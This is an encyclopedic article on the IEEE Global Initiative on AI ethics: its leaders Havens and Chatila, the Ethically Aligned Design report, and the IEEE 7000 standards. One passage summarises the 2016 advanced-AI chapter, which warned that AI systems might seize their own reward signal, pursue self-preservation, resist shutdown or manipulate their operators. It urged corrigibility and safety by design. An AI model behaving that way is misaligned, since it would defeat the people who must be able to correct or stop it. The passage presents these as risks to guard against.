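# The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems and Its Leaders

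## Who led the program and what powers they had

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (the Global Initiative) is a volunteer program on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robots. The standards arm of IEEE, the engineers' professional body, launched it in April 2016. Its volunteers wrote a long report, *Ethically Aligned Design*, which went through two public drafts (2016 and 2017) before a first edition in 2019. They also proposed subjects for the IEEE 7000 series of technical standards. In 2024 IEEE renewed the program as the Global Initiative 2.0, with more attention to generative AI.

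John C. Havens and Raja Chatila led the program in its first years. Havens, the executive director, was an author and former public relations executive. Chatila, the chair, was a roboticist in Paris. They could convene people, guide the writing of a text and suggest standards, but they could not issue a standard or commit IEEE to a position.

### IEEE and Industry Connections

In 2019, IEEE had over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries, according to the first edition of its *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE's bylaws establish the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), whose task includes "voluntary consensus standardization" under the *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual*. Its best-known standard is 802.11, the basis for Wi-Fi.

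The Global Initiative is an "Industry Connections" activity, one of several dozen exploratory groups that IEEE SA hosts outside its formal process for producing standards. IEEE SA's *Welcome to the Industry Connections Program* says these groups may produce proposals for standards, white papers, peer-reviewed guides, position papers, workshops and databases. Rudi Schubert, who directs the program, told IEEE SA in an interview that "participants can do anything except standards." A group that wants a standard must propose one, and a separate working group then drafts it under stricter rules.

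Under the IEEE SA operations manual (2023), in the version its governance board approved in April 2025, organizers seeking approval for a new activity first submit a document stating its purpose, timeframe and deliverables. The Industry Connections Committee schedules a review within 30 days and may hear the organizers in person. The committee can only make a recommendation, and the Entity Collaborative Activities Governance Board makes the decision. The board's chair also appoints the committee's members for one-year terms, according to IEEE SA's *About the Industry Connections Committee (ICCom)*.

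A charter lasts two years, and IEEE SA tells organizers on the application form to request an extension before it expires. The committee reviews each activity at least once a year and can recommend closing it even if its chair has not asked for that, but only the governance board can end it. A chair who wants to change a group's purpose must repeat the whole approval procedure.

The minutes of the committee's December 2024 meeting (IEEE SA, 2024) show how three activities ended. One on the ethics of extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) had "graduated" into a standards project, P7030. Another, on electric vehicles in India and Asia, had expired. A research group on autonomy and AI in defense systems closed at its chair's request.

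In return for accepting this supervision, a group gets free help from IEEE SA's staff, who provide an adviser, a website, help with electing officers and writing procedures, and guidance on publishing. Schubert put the number of activities at around 20 in 2016 and around 50 by 2020. The Global Initiative joined early in that expansion. Its number on its IEEE SA website is IC16-002, which would make it the second proposal of 2016 under the current numbering scheme.

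The 2025 manual was published nine years after the program began, so details of procedure may have changed, but the basic arrangement has not. IEEE presented the Global Initiative as an Industry Connections program at its launch and still described it as an "authorized activity" within that scheme in 2019.

### The launch in 2016

IEEE first called the program the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems. The plan it announced already had the program's later structure. Several committees would propose standards projects and language for codes of conduct, and an Executive Committee of experts in AI and ethics would provide "strategic guidance". Anyone could join. The participants first met in person that August, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in The Hague.

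IEEE said in a later background note that the motive was "to move beyond the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding these technologies. The founders wanted to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation and reduce public fear. This was an assumption of the program, not a finding, and it was convenient for an organization that needs companies to take part, since it implies that ethics costs them little. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Ethically Aligned Design* page advertised a January 2017 webinar, under the slogan "Ethics is the new Green", that offered to explain how organizations could benefit.

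The initiative's name changed twice in under two years. By December 2016, when the first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) came out, it was called the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems. The present wording, "Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems", was in use by the second draft a year later. It reflects a preference explained in the first edition: the participants found "AI" too vague and used "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) wherever they could. They used "autonomous" in a modest sense, for a system that can still accomplish its tasks within a given domain when the environment there changes.

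### Officers, committees and patrons

At the start of 2017, Chatila was a research director at CNRS, the French national research center, and head of the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics (ISIR) in Paris. He had worked on robot navigation, motion planning and learning, and had been president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society in 2014 and 2015. He also sat on CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of research in digital science.

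The vice chair, Kay Firth-Butterfield, was a barrister and part-time judge in the United Kingdom who had moved into AI policy in Texas. She ran an organization there called AI Austin and had co-founded a consortium at the University of Texas on the law and policy of AI and robotics.

Havens had been a professional actor for some fifteen years, then an executive vice president at the public relations firm Porter Novelli, a vice president of a technology startup and an independent consultant. He wrote on technology and well-being for *Mashable* and *The Guardian*, among other outlets. He seems to have been valuable to the program because he could get busy people to deliver. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol who co-chaired one of the first committees, described the work in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), an article that shares the report's title. Most meetings took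 place by phone, on what Winfield called a very demanding timetable. He thought the first draft "wouldn't have happened without the extraordinary energy and enthusiasm" of Havens. Winfield was plainly an admirer, but as a volunteer he had no evident reason to flatter the staff.

An Executive Committee served under the three officers and by 2019 had fourteen other members. They included Winfield, the AI researchers Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, and Richard Mallah, who also co-chaired the committee on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The committees below the Executive Committee, of which there were eighteen in 2019, did the writing. Thirteen covered subjects such as law, affective computing (machines that detect or simulate emotion), autonomous weapons and classical ethics. The other five handled editing, outreach, communications, high schools and coordination between world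 regions.

The leaders also ran some of these committees. Havens co-chaired the ones on well-being and on personal data, and Chatila co-chaired the one on methods for ethical research and design, so both shaped the text directly as well as overseeing it.

The program depended on patrons inside IEEE. One was Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of IEEE SA. He had trained as a nuclear safety engineer and earlier worked on public policy at the European Patent Office. He spoke for the program at its launch, arguing that ethics should take priority as machines assist people in "critical and sensitive tasks". The participants later thanked him for "leadership and constant support".

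The warmest thanks in the acknowledgments went to Eileen Lach, formerly IEEE's general counsel and chief compliance officer. Her conviction that the subject was urgent is described there as "a strong catalyst" for the program's development within IEEE. By 2019 she was also a member of the Executive Committee and co-chaired the editing committee with Karen Bartleson. Acknowledgments tend to be generous, so it is hard to know exactly how much Lach or IEEE's head of standards did. Still, support from both would have made it easier to start a new kind of program in an engineering body.

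### Who decided what

The volunteers decided most of the program's content. They chose the issues, wrote the chapters, answered public comments and settled disagreements by consensus. IEEE also encouraged them to recommend standards projects, and most of the first fourteen projects in the 7000 series came from one of their committees. But once IEEE approved a project, a working group took over, supported by an established IEEE society such as the Computer Society.

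The Executive Committee could also set the program's direction. According to IEEE SA's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, the committee agreed on the renewed version of the program in 2023. Under the Industry Connections rules, such an agreement is a request, and the governance board makes the final decision on a revised charter.

The manual gives the chair of an activity formal duties toward IEEE. The chair reports on progress, submits changes to the charter, obtains permission to reuse published material and may ask for the activity to end. The manual lists no such duties for the executive director. Havens's influence came from daily management, the two committees he co-chaired and his access to IEEE SA's staff. It may well have been larger than the chair's in practice, as Winfield's account suggests, but it did not extend to IEEE's approval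 of the work.

IEEE kept control of publication. Before the first edition appeared, reviewers checked the chapters for maturity and for consistency with IEEE's policy statements. They also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. Three committees, on autonomous weapons, extended reality and the safety of artificial general intelligence, had no chapter in that edition. The participants attributed this to "timing reasons", and nothing contradicts them. But they added that the missing chapters could appear only after they had passed review and IEEE had accepted them, a condition that mattered for subjects as contentious as weapons.

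IEEE SA's Board of Governors, the highest body to act on the report, passed a resolution that thanked the participants, commended their process and endorsed the first edition, offering it to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance". That edition also carries a notice that its views are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official policy. Together, the two statements amount to a recommendation to read the report, but they do not make its principles binding on IEEE's members or anyone else.

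### What Havens and Chatila stood for, and where they are now

Havens's main focus, human well-being, predates the program. He founded the Happathon Project, a nonprofit that used new technology and positive psychology to increase well-being. He also wrote *Hacking Happiness*, on what people can learn from tracking their own data, and *Heartificial Intelligence*, on preserving human qualities in an age of capable machines. The subtitle of *Ethically Aligned Design* includes the phrase "vision for prioritizing human well-being", which closely matches this work.

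The report argues that nobody can show that a system benefits humanity without indicators of benefit. The usual indicators are profit, gross domestic product (GDP), consumption and occupational safety. These leave out psychological, social and environmental effects and economic fairness, so a system can score well on all of them and still leave people worse off. The report concludes that developers should treat increased well-being as a primary measure of success and use broader metrics to catch unintended harms.

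The argument is sound but incomplete. It leaves others to choose the metrics and their weights, and people who agree that GDP is too narrow can disagree sharply about both. A company also needs a reason to accept a measure that lowers its profit, and a voluntary report cannot provide one.

Chatila emphasizes human responsibility for what machines do. The chapter from the committee he co-chaired is based on the idea that "machines should serve humans and not the other way around." Elsewhere in the volume, the participants urged governments and industry to identify decisions that no one should delegate to a machine, keep effective human control over those decisions, and settle who is legally responsible when a system causes harm. Because the volume is a collective text, it is evidence of what the two leaders were prepared to publish, but only indirect evidence of what either would have written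 alone.

Chatila has continued to work on these questions. The publication list at ISIR includes a 2023 chapter he wrote with Katherine Evans and others, *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, and a co-authored opinion on the ethics of generative AI from France's national pilot committee for digital ethics. In August 2025 he gave a public lecture in Brittany on whether machines will replace human beings (Chatila, 2025, *Intelligence Artificielle*). That November he spoke in Grenoble about generative AI in scientific research. His slides, *Enjeux éthiques de l'Intelligence Artificielle générative pour la recherche scientifique* (Chatila, 2025), begin with the attractions, mainly saved time and more publications, and then turn to the technology's limitations.

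Havens is still at IEEE SA, as a director for emerging technologies and strategic development, but he now works mainly on sustainability. IEEE SA's *John C. Havens* calls him the "Founding Executive Director" of the Global Initiative and lists his current program as Planet Positive 2030, a sustainability program. He is its global director. Like the Global Initiative, Planet Positive 2030 pairs a staff director with a volunteer chair. A speaker biography from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, names Maike Luiken as the program's chair. Luiken also sits on the 2026 Industry Connections Committee, which reviews activities like the Global Initiative.

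Chatila's position is less clear. He is professor emeritus at Sorbonne University and gave that affiliation for both of his 2025 talks, with no IEEE title on the opening slides. OECD's *Raja Chatila*, an undated event biography, describes him in the present tense as chair of the Global Initiative, as do undated profiles at the Proceedings of the IEEE and in the World Economic Forum's *Raja Chatila*. Only Better Societies' *Raja Chatila*, an undated profile on a preview version of a website, describes him as a former chair. Such pages often go years without an update, so the present-tense descriptions are poor evidence that he still holds the post, and the Better Societies profile is too weak to establish when he left.

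## The report Ethically Aligned Design, 2016 to 2019

*Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) describes problems that designers of autonomous and intelligent systems may face and gives advice on each. Typically a committee states an "issue", gives some background, recommends a response and lists further reading. For example, the committee on design methods raised the use of "black-box" software, which even the developers who use it often do not fully understand. It advised engineers to use such components "only with extraordinary caution and ethical care."

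### Two drafts and a first edition

The first draft appeared on 13 December 2016. Over a hundred experts had worked on its eight sections: general principles, embedding values in machines, design methods, advanced AI, personal data, autonomous weapons, economic and humanitarian issues, and law. IEEE counted more than eighty issues and "candidate recommendations" in it, meaning recommendations still open to debate. IEEE cautioned that committee members might not yet agree on the content and that the draft was neither a code of conduct nor a policy statement. Readers had until 6 March 2017 to comment, and they sent in over 200 pages.

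Commenters often complained that the first draft was too Western, and its contributors had acknowledged that most of them came from North America and Europe. According to IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the second draft, the program responded by recruiting members from countries including China, Japan, Brazil and Iran, commissioning a report from newer members on AI ethics in their regions, and adding a committee on classical ethics to cover traditions such as Confucianism and Ubuntu. It also began a glossary because commenters wanted key terms used consistently. The program had intended to accept or review every comment directly, but it received too many.

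The second draft came out on 12 December 2017. By then more than 250 people were involved, and there were more than 120 issues and candidate recommendations. The draft added five sections, on affective computing, classical ethics, policy, mixed reality and well-being. IEEE set a comment deadline of 12 March 2018, and this time the responses ran to over 300 pages.

The consultation was only partly as broad as that figure suggests. Intel, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 all responded, but sixteen of the roughly seventy submissions in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* came from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. There was also some overlap between commenters and authors, as two people from ARTICLE 19 are listed among the contributors to the 2019 chapter on principles.

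The program planned to have its committees vote on every candidate recommendation under IEEE SA's consensus rules and expected to arrange the final text by theme. The 2019 first edition instead kept chapters that mostly followed the committees. IEEE explained the removal of the word "candidate" by referring to a "vetting process" in the program's community, but its account of that process contains no tally of votes. The first edition's recommendations are therefore advice that survived review, and it is unclear how many volunteers supported each one.

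The number of volunteers is uncertain. The resolution by IEEE SA's Board of Governors credits more than a thousand experts, while the opening chapter refers to "hundreds". The larger figure may include the groups drafting standards, which had over 400 members by late 2017. The board passed its resolution while the text was still in final editing, so its endorsement is best understood as approval of the project and the volume as a whole, not of each recommendation.

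### Three pillars and eight principles

The first edition rests on three "pillars". Universal Human Values means systems should respect human rights, increase well-being and serve everyone, not just a small group, one nation or a corporation. Political Self-Determination and Data Agency ties political freedom to people's control over the data that represents them. Technical Dependability means systems should reliably and safely do what their designers intended, in a way others can check.

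Ethically Aligned Design turns these pillars into eight general principles, which are requirements for the people who build and operate the systems. The first draft had four principles and the second had five.

| 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | What the 2019 principle demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human benefit | Human rights | Human rights | Respect, promote and protect internationally recognized rights |
| – | Well-being | Well-being | Make increased well-being a primary criterion of success |
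| – | – | Data agency | Let people access and securely share their data and keep control over their identity |
| – | – | Effectiveness | Give evidence that the system works and suits its purpose |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Make the basis of a particular decision always discoverable |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Provide an unambiguous rationale for all decisions |
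| Education and awareness | Awareness of misuse | Awareness of misuse | Guard against all potential misuses and risks |
| – | – | Competence | Specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and adhere to it |

The 2016 version already had a section on personal data, and making data agency a principle extended this concern to the whole report. The volunteers argued that "digital consent is a misnomer", because people click through long terms without reading them. They proposed that each person should have a software agent to decide, case by case, who may process which data and for what purpose.

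Effectiveness and competence are the most practical additions. Under effectiveness, developers should define measures of performance, make the results available to users, certifiers and regulators, and report sampling error. For driverless cars, they should be able to produce the figures for a single vehicle and for a whole fleet. Competence concerns operators. The volunteers feared that operators would stop questioning a machine once its decisions seemed normal, so they wanted them to know when to doubt or overrule it. An outsider could check whether a company had done most of these things.

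Other principles are much harder to satisfy. One requires guarding against *all* potential misuses of a product, which nobody can do because nobody can list them. *Ethically Aligned Design* gives more modest advice under this principle. It says developers should reduce the opportunities for misuse and public bodies should educate people, perhaps through police workshops similar to school safety lectures.

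### From principle to advice: human rights

The volunteers based the human rights principle in Ethically Aligned Design on existing treaties, among them the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so they did not have to invent a list of values. They conceded that programming rights directly into a machine "may be difficult or impossible", since what a right requires depends on the situation. They therefore placed the duty on the machine's makers, and advised companies to treat human rights as part of their risk assessment, using methods adapted from United Nations guidance for business.

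*Ethically Aligned Design* makes four recommendations under this principle. Governments and others should set up standards and regulatory bodies to oversee these systems and make their actions traceable. There should be a way to translate legal obligations into technical requirements, with room for different cultures and legal systems. Systems "should always be subordinate to human judgment and control." For the foreseeable future, they should not be granted rights equal to human rights. The 2016 draft had earlier versions of the first two recommendations but not the last two.

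The treaties do not settle how much independence a machine may have, so the advice on human control does not follow from them alone. It presumably also depends on the premise that someone must be able to stop a violation and answer for it, and that only a human can do so. That is reasonable, but requiring human control "always" is a strong condition. Emil Vlad, an engineer who commented on the second draft, noted that some automated systems, such as flight management systems in aircraft, cause accidents if they stop, so they need to keep working safely in a reduced mode. He proposed a manual override wherever the task is within human ability.

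His qualification matters because some machines do tasks that no person could take over. For these machines, human control has to mean deciding in advance where to use them, watching their results and keeping the power to withdraw them. Under the competence principle, which comes close to this view, organizations should write policies that specify when an operator might need to override the system.

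### Explaining the decisions of large models

The accountability principle is the hardest to reconcile with current AI. In the list of principles, it requires "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". The heading of the chapter's section on accountability omits the word "all", and the text does not explain the difference.

Today's large language models cannot meet either version. A model calculates its answer using billions of numbers set during training. Engineers can record the calculations, but nobody can yet use that record to explain fully why the model gave the answer it did. The model can write an explanation if asked, but the same process generates that explanation, which may leave out whatever determined the answer.

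The volunteers already knew of the difficulty in 2016, when their draft described deep learning, the method behind these models, as a growing source of black-box software whose results nobody could fully inspect or justify by ordinary means. Vlad raised it again in IEEE's collected comments. He wrote that an algorithm can be completely open to view and still be unintelligible, and that people often use AI because a problem is too complex for them. He suggested treating this as a trade-off between risk and benefit, provided that everyone affected is informed and takes part in the decision. That condition is also hard to meet, since people refused a loan because of a model's output have usually had no say in the bank's decision to use the model.

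The 2019 edition kept the strict wording, but its discussion of transparency includes an admission, absent from the 2016 draft, that the actions of a nondeterministic system "may defy simple explanation". Taken literally, the accountability principle would rule out large models for any decision it covers. It makes more sense as an aspiration, although the volunteers called their principles "imperatives".

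The detailed advice is easier to follow. *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends that developers and operators register a system's intended use, training data, algorithms and optimization goals, among other things, so that people can always find out who is legally responsible for the system. A company could do most of this for a large model now, if it were willing to disclose its training data.

The transparency recommendations are also more realistic than the principle above them. They call for measurable levels of transparency that differ by audience. The owner of a care robot might get a "why-did-you-do-that" button. A certification agency would see the algorithms and how the developers verified them, and an accident investigator would get the equivalent of a flight recorder. This advice led to P7001, one of the IEEE 7000 standards projects.

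### The chapters left out

Two of the three chapters missing from the first edition, those on autonomous weapons and advanced AI, had been public since 2016, so the volunteers already had text to work from. Revision and review may still have taken longer than expected. There is no direct evidence that IEEE held back either chapter because of its content.

The 2016 chapter on advanced AI dealt with superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that are highly capable across many tasks. The committee thought such systems might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It argued that unintended behavior becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. For instance, a developer might specify a goal badly, and the system might learn to take control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. Drawing on the philosopher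 Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the committee added that a capable system with almost any goal may try to acquire resources and preserve itself, because both help it reach that goal.

It recommended that research teams put much more effort into safety as capabilities grow, and set them five aims:

- contribute to research on known safety problems;
- make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to their operators;
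- build secure environments for testing systems that may be unsafe;
- ensure that systems fail gracefully when they meet unexpected conditions;
- keep systems "corrigible", so that they do not resist being shut down or modified.

The committee also warned that safety may be hard to add later. It drew an analogy to the programming language C, whose designers chose a compact way to mark the end of a piece of text, which left programs open to an attack that was still common decades later. The committee therefore said that AI systems should be "safe by design". A system that would manipulate its operators if nothing prevented it does not meet this standard. Restrictions and monitors should serve as a backup, not the main defense.

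The chapter called for review boards of impartial experts and for a special review after certain events, such as a system improving itself rapidly or performing far better than expected. It also recommended that researchers share safety findings openly and be able to raise concerns about their own laboratory without retribution. The committee accepted that publishing other research could carry risks.

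By late 2017 the program's tone had become more skeptical. The summary of the second draft refers to "alleged" AGI and attributes the claim of growing danger to "some theories", although it still concludes that some designs probably cannot be aligned with human interests. The chapter appears only in the two drafts of EAD. The program returned to AI safety in its 2024 relaunch, which uses the phrase "safety by design", one word different from a phrase in the old chapter.

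In its 2016 chapter, the weapons committee asked technical organizations to accept that "meaningful human control" of weapons benefits society. It wanted audit trails to establish who was accountable for an attack. It warned that autonomous weapons are suited to covert use, may behave unpredictably and can escalate conflicts quickly. It also warned that treating their development as legitimate would set a dangerous precedent. These are political as well as technical judgments, so a body that wanted to stay neutral might well have hesitated to make them.

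IEEE later hosted the research group on autonomy and AI in defense systems that closed in December 2024. The group's entry in the governance board's list of terminated activities (IEEE, 2024) gives only a number and a title, and doesn't mention the weapons committee. The two groups shared a subject, but calling one the continuation of the other would be a guess.

Extended reality, which the second draft called "mixed reality", has a clearer history. The committee was concerned with what happens to identity and individual rights when a device can personalize the world a person sees. A separate activity, the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Extended Reality, later took up the subject. In September 2024 it asked to continue for another year, according to a committee's minutes (IEEE, 2024), but it ended that December, when its work moved into the standards project P7030.

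### Claims of influence

IEEE stated in 2019 that the drafts had informed its work with the United Nations, the European Commission, the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and many national and city governments. As its most specific evidence, IEEE said that draft guidelines on trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group on AI named EAD as "a major source of their inspiration". Even if IEEE's account is accurate, the acknowledgment does not show which provisions came from EAD. Ideas also passed from the European draft to EAD, whose first edition refers readers to that draft in a note on trust.

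The evidence that EAD influenced the OECD is weaker. IEEE wrote that EAD had been "guiding policy creation" there and at the United Nations, but cited no document from either organization. However, two contributors to EAD's chapter on principles, Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe, were members of the OECD's expert group on AI. The OECD also influenced EAD, whose definition of well-being draws on the organization's guidelines for measuring it.

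In AI ethics, similar wording is poor evidence that one document influenced another. In the second draft, the program thanked other organizations for earlier statements on AI ethics, including one on "algorithmic transparency and accountability" from the US policy arm of the Association for Computing Machinery. A later document that endorses transparency and accountability could have taken them from many sources besides EAD.

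IBM's guide for designers, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, praises the program's large-scale focus on AI ethics and says it "should be mirrored in businesses and working groups of all sizes." IEEE reproduced this passage in its overview of the first edition, but the praise does not show that IBM adopted any of EAD's recommendations. The same overview quotes Alan Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, who admired the report's emphasis on human flourishing. He was speaking at an IEEE congress and said he was proud to belong to its community.

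The effects inside IEEE are easier to trace. By 2019 the program's work had led to a certification program and courses on AI ethics, in addition to the standards projects. IEEE SA also set up the Council on Extended Intelligence with the MIT Media Lab to promote data agency and broader measures of prosperity. These examples show that EAD led to further activity, but not whether engineers who read it designed different products.

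### Objections and replies

Several people who commented on the second draft doubted that a voluntary text could change much. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, cited banking, car manufacturing and pharmaceuticals as industries where self-regulation had failed. He asked IEEE to admit the problem and recommend independent checks. The 2016 draft had already proposed an international body, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, to review products before and after their release. The first edition called for certification by qualified agencies "with participation or control of public authorities". IEEE could recommend such arrangements but could not impose them on companies.

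Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, wanted less oversight and more responsibility for individual employees. She thought a single page of questions, including "what will we not do?", would change behavior more than a full report. She also asked for more economists, anthropologists and other social scientists among the authors. The program later produced a shorter guide for companies, the audience Rivoire had in mind. *Ethically Aligned Design for Business* is still much longer than one page, and it offers advice on hiring and skills and a framework for judging how ready a firm is to introduce AI ethics.

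Vlad's most radical objection was that engineers should not build values into systems at all. He wanted them to make neutral products, like knives, and let users load their own ethical values as settings. The comparison works poorly for machines that learn, because someone has to choose the training data, the goal and the default settings, and most users will never change the defaults. The first edition rejects his approach by making developers responsible for misuse and well-being. It still leaves room for local values, since the chapter on embedding values begins by identifying the norms of the community that will use the system.

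He was more persuasive about incentives. In his experience, safety work often went undone because managers faced pressure on cost and schedule, not because engineers objected. He thought the most effective remedy was to make companies legally responsible for the cost of accidents. The first edition partly supports this view by recommending that legislatures and courts clarify liability, where possible, before a system goes into use.

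## The IEEE 7000 standards that grew out of the program

The first fourteen projects in the 7000 series, numbered P7000 to P7013, dealt with matters such as privacy, bias and human well-being, whereas most IEEE standards help devices work together or work safely.

### From a committee's idea to a standard

The first project, which became IEEE 7000, came from the committee on design methods that Chatila co-chaired. A project begins when IEEE SA's Standards Board approves a "project authorization request". According to IEEE (2021), the board approved the request for P7000 on 30 June 2016. This was soon after the program's launch and almost six months before the first draft of EAD, so the standard and the report were developed at the same time.

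The Computer Society sponsored P7000, and its committee on software and systems engineering oversaw the working group. The members were volunteers, including engineers, philosophers and consultants. They held hundreds of online discussions over five years, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021), and produced a 79-page standard.

A balloting group then votes on the finished draft. The international edition of IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), lists 77 people who voted, 18 of whom had also been in the 43-member working group. The working group thanked Havens for his contributions, but formally he was one of the 77 voters. The Standards Board approved the text on 16 June 2021, and IEEE published it that September. The board can also modify or withdraw projects, as it did with several unrelated ones in winter 2024–25, according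 to IEEE (2025).

A standard usually takes two to three years to go from authorization to approval, according to *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering*, a review of research and standards. IEEE 7000 took five years. The projects on algorithmic bias and fail-safe design existed by December 2017 but did not become standards until 2024.

Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the P7000 group, recalled in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* that the group surveyed its members in the first months and decided that the standard should not mainly be about "better AI". The group also chose to have design teams discover values by talking to the people affected, instead of starting from a list of principles. EAD, the program's best-known report, is built around such a list, so it differs on this point from IEEE 7000, the program's best-known standard.

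### The fourteen original projects

In the first edition of EAD, IEEE identified the committees that inspired eight of the fourteen projects. Havens or Chatila co-chaired the committees behind six of those eight, so the two probably influenced the choice of subjects more than the finished standards.

| Project | Subject | Inspiring committee | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | Design methods | Published (7000-2021) |
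| P7001 | Transparency | General principles | Published (7001-2021) |
| P7002 | Data privacy process | Personal data | Published (7002-2022) |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | – | Published (7003-2024) |
| P7004 | Child and student data | Personal data | Unfinished |
| P7005 | Employers' handling of staff data | Personal data | Published (7005-2021) |
| P7006 | Personal data AI agent | Personal data | Unclear |
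| P7007 | Shared concepts for ethical robotics | – | Published (7007-2021) |
| P7008 | Nudging by machines | Affective computing | Unfinished |
| P7009 | Fail-safe design | – | Published (7009-2024) |
| P7010 | Effects on well-being | Well-being | Published (7010-2020) |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | – | Unfinished |
| P7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | – | Published (7012-2025) |
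| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | – | Unclear |

Most of these statuses come from IEEE's portfolio of AI standards. A more recent list, IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, shows that 7012 has been published and confirms that P7011 is unfinished. P7004 was evidently restarted, since the program listed it in 2017 but the current authorization in IEEE's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance* dates from June 2020.

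P7006 and P7013 are missing from the portfolio. IEEE may well have dropped them, though their absence is weaker evidence of that than a withdrawal notice would be. The loss of P7006 would matter to the program because EAD had proposed that everyone have a software agent to manage their data. IEEE 7012 partly overlaps with P7006, since it covers privacy terms that a person can offer and a machine can read and accept.

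IEEE has since added many projects to the series. The published ones include IEEE 7014-2024, on systems that imitate empathy, and a 2026 companion on imitated empathy in general-purpose AI that acts as a person's partner.

### IEEE 7000: from values to system requirements

IEEE 7000 is a procedure for design teams. It sets no limit on what a product may do, and it applies to any system, with or without AI. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the steps. Till Winkler was also in the working group, so the account comes from insiders.

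One of their examples is an app that tracks the location of older customers inside a fashion store. The team first describes how and where people would use the system and identifies everyone it would affect. A "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and engineering, guides the work, but the rest of the team still shares responsibility for ethics.

The team and representatives of the affected groups then answer three questions, each taken from a moral theory:

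- What good and bad effects would the system have if many people used it? (utilitarianism)
- How would it affect people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the team members' own principles does it touch that they would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

If the system is meant for a culture with another ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition. The questions can produce many answers. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna found 54 values that the platform could harm and 63 that it could promote.

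The team groups the answers under "core values", which people want for their own sake. In the store, one core value was helpfulness. Its "value qualities" are the forms it takes in that setting, such as quick access to a sales assistant. A product feature then makes the quality possible, such as a large green button that calls staff. People seldom mention every aspect of a value, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy. For example, a customer worried about privacy may object to the sale of recordings but overlook other rights in European data protection law.

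Spiekermann and Winkler warn against consulting lists of values at the start. One group of students read such a list and concluded that privacy was the main issue in the store. Another group skipped the list, visited the store and talked to older customers, who cared most about getting help. The comparison is suggestive, but only the second group visited the store, and that alone might explain the result.

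Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They consider whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organization is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking. They also consider the environment and existing ethical guidelines. Privacy might move above helpfulness at this stage because the law protects it, regardless of what customers said. The ranking sets the priorities for development, so a low-ranked value will presumably get less time and money. This makes it hard to fully accept Spiekermann and Winkler's claim that the method does not treat core values as trade-offs.

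The team then turns each pair of core value and value quality into an "ethical value requirement". For privacy and informed consent, the requirement might be that users can consent easily, with instantly accessible information that a layperson can understand. Where possible, the team sets a threshold that can be tested later. Some requirements concern the organization instead of the software, such as having enough staff in the store to answer a help button.

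Finally, the team lists the "threats" that could stop it from meeting each requirement, and the engineers design a "control" for each one. A threat to informed consent might be a long page of legal terms that nobody reads, and a control might be a short summary that appears before the app collects any data. For high-risk systems, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, then documents the risk that remains.

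A numbered "Value Register" links every control to the requirement and value behind it. After release, the team records whether the expected benefits appeared and repeats the analysis if something unexpected happens. An outsider with access to the register could see why a company made a choice or which value it neglected. But the company's leaders help rank the values, and a company can still make a bad decision and document it carefully.

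### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 began with EAD's principle that the basis of a particular decision should always be discoverable, and it turns the report's advice that transparency should differ by audience into testable requirements. Alan Winfield and twelve co-authors described the draft standard in *IEEE P7001* (2021), which defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular audience. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behavior, and in a form the audience can understand.

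The draft has five audiences and a scale for each, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). Suppose that a care robot knocks someone over. Each audience needs different information:

- **The user** wants a plain explanation of why it happened. At a higher level, the robot could also answer hypothetical questions, such as what it would do if the user fell.
- **Visitors and the public** need to know that they are dealing with a machine. The scale begins with a requirement that people are unlikely to mistake the system for anything else and that it identifies itself. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it records.
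- **Safety certifiers** need at least a technical specification and evidence of how the maker tested the robot. At higher levels they may need the source code, the materials to repeat the tests and, if the robot learns, details of its training data.
- **Accident investigators** need a record of events before the fall and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** draw on all of this. They may also want evidence about the company, such as certified quality management or an ethical risk assessment.

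An assessor checks whether a system demonstrably has the property required at a given level. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some depended on unfinished research when the article appeared. A buyer could use the scales to set requirements before anyone builds the robot, for example level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators. An assessor could use them to judge an existing product.

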